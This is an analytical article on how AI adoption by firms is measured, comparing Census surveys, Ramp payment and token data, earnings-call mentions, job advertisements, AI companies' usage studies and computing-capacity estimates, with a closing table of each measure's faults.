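The two sources agree much more closely on the change in adoption than on its level. Between March and September, the Census rate rose by 4.9 percentage points and Ramp's by 5.5, though Ramp revised its method during that period, which could explain part of its rise. Payment data that show twice the true adoption rate may still indicate fairly well whether adoption is speeding up or slowing down.

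JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses a second set of payment data, on the bank's small-business customers. It counts firms that have ever paid for AI as adopters, but only those that paid during the period being measured as users. The user figure can show firms giving up AI, but the adopter figure, like other "ever used" figures, can't.

### Headlines about falling use

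In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart, based on the Census survey, and reported that AI adoption was trending down at large companies. The rate at firms with 250 or more employees had slipped from about 14% to 12%. In late November, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from newer data that the share of American workers at firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy".

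Both reported the survey as it stood, but its question covered only AI used in production, and the Bureau replaced it that month. The first results from the broader question put the rate at 17.3% of all firms. Under that question, the rate at the largest firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. The dip may have been a real fall in the use of AI in production, or it may have been noise in a small group of firms. Either way, it was not a sign that firms were losing interest in AI, though most readers would have taken the headlines to mean that.

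Company talk, by contrast, overstates adoption. FactSet, a financial data firm, counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mention "AI" on their quarterly earnings calls with investors. About 180 did so in the second quarter of 2023 and about 300 in the third quarter of 2025. In late 2023, between 3% and 5% of American firms, depending on size, told the Census Bureau that they used AI in production.

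More than a third of the largest companies were talking about AI when hardly any firms reported using it. Over the next two years, the number talking about it grew by about two-thirds, while the rate of use at the larger firms in the survey more than doubled. S&P 500 companies are much bigger than the typical firm with 250 employees, which explains part of the gap between the two rates. But a mention can also refer to a product the company sells, a plan, a competitor or an analyst's question. The count shows that investors want to hear about AI, and it would probably have risen about as much if use had grown half as fast.

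Some companies have made false claims about their AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 it settled, without a fine, a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people still had to step in on most orders. That April, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

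Three cases can't show how common such claims are, but they do suggest that firms tend to overstate their use of AI when investors are listening. A count of mentions includes these false claims along with the true ones. The same pressure may affect surveys of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of whose firms used AI. But nine in ten executives also said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, which they would be unlikely to say if they only wanted to impress.

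### Patents, earnings calls and job advertisements

What companies say on earnings calls can still be useful as one step in tracking a technology. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2025), Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues looked for phrases that were new in influential patents, kept those that also came up on earnings calls, and then searched for them in online job advertisements to see where and for whom the technology was creating work.

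Technologies appear in patents first, partly because the method starts from patents. An inventor also has to describe a technology before a company can discuss it with investors. Earnings calls come next, when executives think the technology matters to their business. Job advertisements come last and are the closest of the three to actual use, because offering a salary to someone who knows a technology is a bigger commitment than mentioning it to analysts.

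Over half of the most economically important technologies came from two parts of the United States, Silicon Valley and the north-eastern corridor, and hiring for them took around 50 years to spread fully across the country. Early jobs went mainly to highly skilled people, and later ones increasingly to less skilled people. A technology could therefore appear in patents or earnings calls decades before most places had any jobs connected with it.

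Job advertisements are also a flawed measure of AI use. Some are for people who will build the technology rather than use it, and employers may add "AI skills" to an advertisement because it sounds modern. More seriously, a firm can give its existing staff a chatbot without advertising any jobs. Advertisements probably track the adoption of machine tools and databases better than that of chatbots, because those older technologies needed specialists.

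A more direct way to look ahead is to ask firms about their plans. In Census Bureau surveys between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms, depending on the survey, expected to use AI within six months. The actual rate was 21.7% at the end of June and 25.0% at the start of November, so the plans were close and, if anything, slightly low. Earlier plans were less accurate. Research described by TechInformed, a technology news site, found that use at first fell short of firms' expectations, then grew faster than expected, and matched expectations fairly well by late 2025.

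### The same number of firms using much more

A firm that answers yes to the Census question may have one employee who uses a chatbot for a trivial task, or a thousand agents writing code. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives who use AI average only an hour and a half a week. Allen reports that 35% of the American executives used it for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

Among Ramp's customers that paid for AI in September 2026, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee per month, less than one ordinary $20 subscription for each person. The median among the top 1% was $9,568. The adoption rate counts firms at both levels equally, which Ramp gave as its reason for changing its index. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp said that the share of firms using AI was rapidly approaching 100%, though it was still under 60% in Ramp's own data, and that it would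 now concentrate on intensity.

Intensity of use can grow very fast while the share of firms using AI stays flat. In both September and October, 40.6% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI. Ramp also tracks the tokens that some of its customers buy. AI companies measure and charge for use in tokens, which are chunks of text roughly the length of a short word. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, the total number of tokens these customers bought rose by 37.1%, while OpenAI's share of them fell from 40.2% to 37.2%. These figures imply that the customers bought about 27% more OpenAI tokens in four weeks, growth that the adoption rate did not show.

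Weekly token figures fluctuate, and they cover only firms that use Ramp's tool for managing token spending. Those firms probably have larger AI bills than most, since they saw a need for the tool. Ramp sells the tool, so the company benefits if people think AI bills need watching.

Spending is a poor measure of token use because prices keep falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 about six months later. A firm whose bill stayed the same could have been using 69% more tokens by the end of that period.

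Recent spending figures are also provisional. In the same post, Ramp reported that monthly spending per employee at the top 1% of firms had dropped by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. It discussed what the drop meant for AI companies but warned that the numbers could change. A later version of the index puts August at $8,568, which is 7% above the July figure in the post, so spending did not fall unless July has since been revised up by a similar amount. Late transactions had already raised the July figure once, from the $7,401 that TechInformed reported in the summer.

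Firms can also use more tokens without getting more work done. An agent typically resends the history of a task to the model at every step, so taking more steps can multiply the token count without changing the result. AI companies store this repeated text and charge less for it, and Ramp uses the share of these "cached" tokens as a sign of how much agents are doing. Its Ramp Economics Lab reported on 30 November that people still direct and supervise most of the AI work that firms pay for.

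### Records that the sellers hold

The companies that sell AI have the most detailed records of its use. Google's ATLAS study analyzed 14.65 million exchanges from the Gemini app, AI Mode and Google's API over two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details, sorted the exchanges into work and private use, and matched the work exchanges to a US government list of occupations and their tasks.

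Iscenko and colleagues found AI use in occupations that together employ 88% of American workers. An occupation counted if it had even one group of users, so 88% is not the share of workers who use AI. But in the median occupation with any AI use, workers used it for only 21% of the listed tasks, and workers in only 3% of occupations used it for more than three-quarters of them. Less than 10% of the conversations about non-routine office work were attempts to have the AI do a whole task.

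The researchers conclude that their data don't support the claim that AI is about to automate white-collar work on a massive scale. But the data could hardly support it, because they leave out the content of paid requests through the programming interface, Google's software for companies and its coding agents, where one would expect most of the automation. As a company that sells AI, Google also has an interest in reassuring the public about jobs. The researchers state plainly what the data omit, and their study is an honest account of how people talk to Google's chatbots.

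Anthropic's first study of this kind, by Kunal Handa and colleagues in February 2025, covered about four million conversations with Claude. It found a similar depth of use, with about 4% of occupations using AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks. Like Google's study, it left out use through the programming interface. When Anthropic examined that use later in the year, 77% of it followed patterns in which customers hand over the whole task, compared with about half in its chatbot. The use that Google's study left out may differ from the rest in the same way.

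OpenAI's study, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues in September 2025, covered only its consumer plans, not the accounts that companies buy. By then, over 70% of messages were unrelated to work. In Google's data, the non-work share was 86%. The difference could come from the later date, the inclusion of a search product, or how each company's software classifies work use.

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its average business customer's use of "reasoning" tokens, the text a model produces while working out an answer, had grown about 320-fold in a year. Models that work this way had been on sale for only a few months when that year began, so the growth started from almost nothing. OpenAI was also preparing to raise money, which gave it a reason to publish a figure that showed fast growth.

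Nobody outside the AI companies can check their records, and each company sees only its own customers. A firm that switches from ChatGPT to Claude disappears from OpenAI's records and appears in Anthropic's, so only payment data or a survey can show whether a lost customer stopped using AI or changed supplier.

Estimates of computing capacity avoid this problem because they count the chips that all AI companies buy. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had been doubling about every ten months since 2019. This capacity sets an upper limit on total AI use. But the same chips also train new models and serve personal use, and better software gets more tokens out of each chip, so capacity estimates cannot measure how much of the growth comes from firms.

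### Matching measures to questions

| Question about AI in firms | What attention data show | Better measure | Its main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many firms use AI? | Interest among the whole public, most of whom buy nothing for a firm | Census Bureau and Eurostat surveys | The rate depends heavily on the wording, and Eurostat's is over a year old |
| How many firms pay for it? | Bursts of interest when companies launch or announce products | Ramp's payment records | Ramp's customers pay for AI more often than similar firms elsewhere |
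| How heavily do firms use it? | Almost nothing, because programs don't search | Token counts | They cover few firms, and agents inflate them by resending text |
| What do employees use it for? | Topics that people look up, mostly outside work | Usage records such as those of Iscenko and colleagues | The sellers hold them and leave out much business use |
| How much AI do firms use inside other software? | Almost nothing, because employees didn't go looking for it | Surveys that name the features | Employees may not know that a feature uses AI |
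| Do agents work without supervision? | Curiosity about agents | Ramp's share of cached tokens | It is an indirect sign, and prices and software design also affect it |
| How many more firms will use AI soon? | What executives want investors to hear | The Census Bureau's question about the next six months | It reaches only six months ahead |
| How much could everybody use in total? | Excitement about investment in AI | Estimates of computing capacity | They include training and private use |
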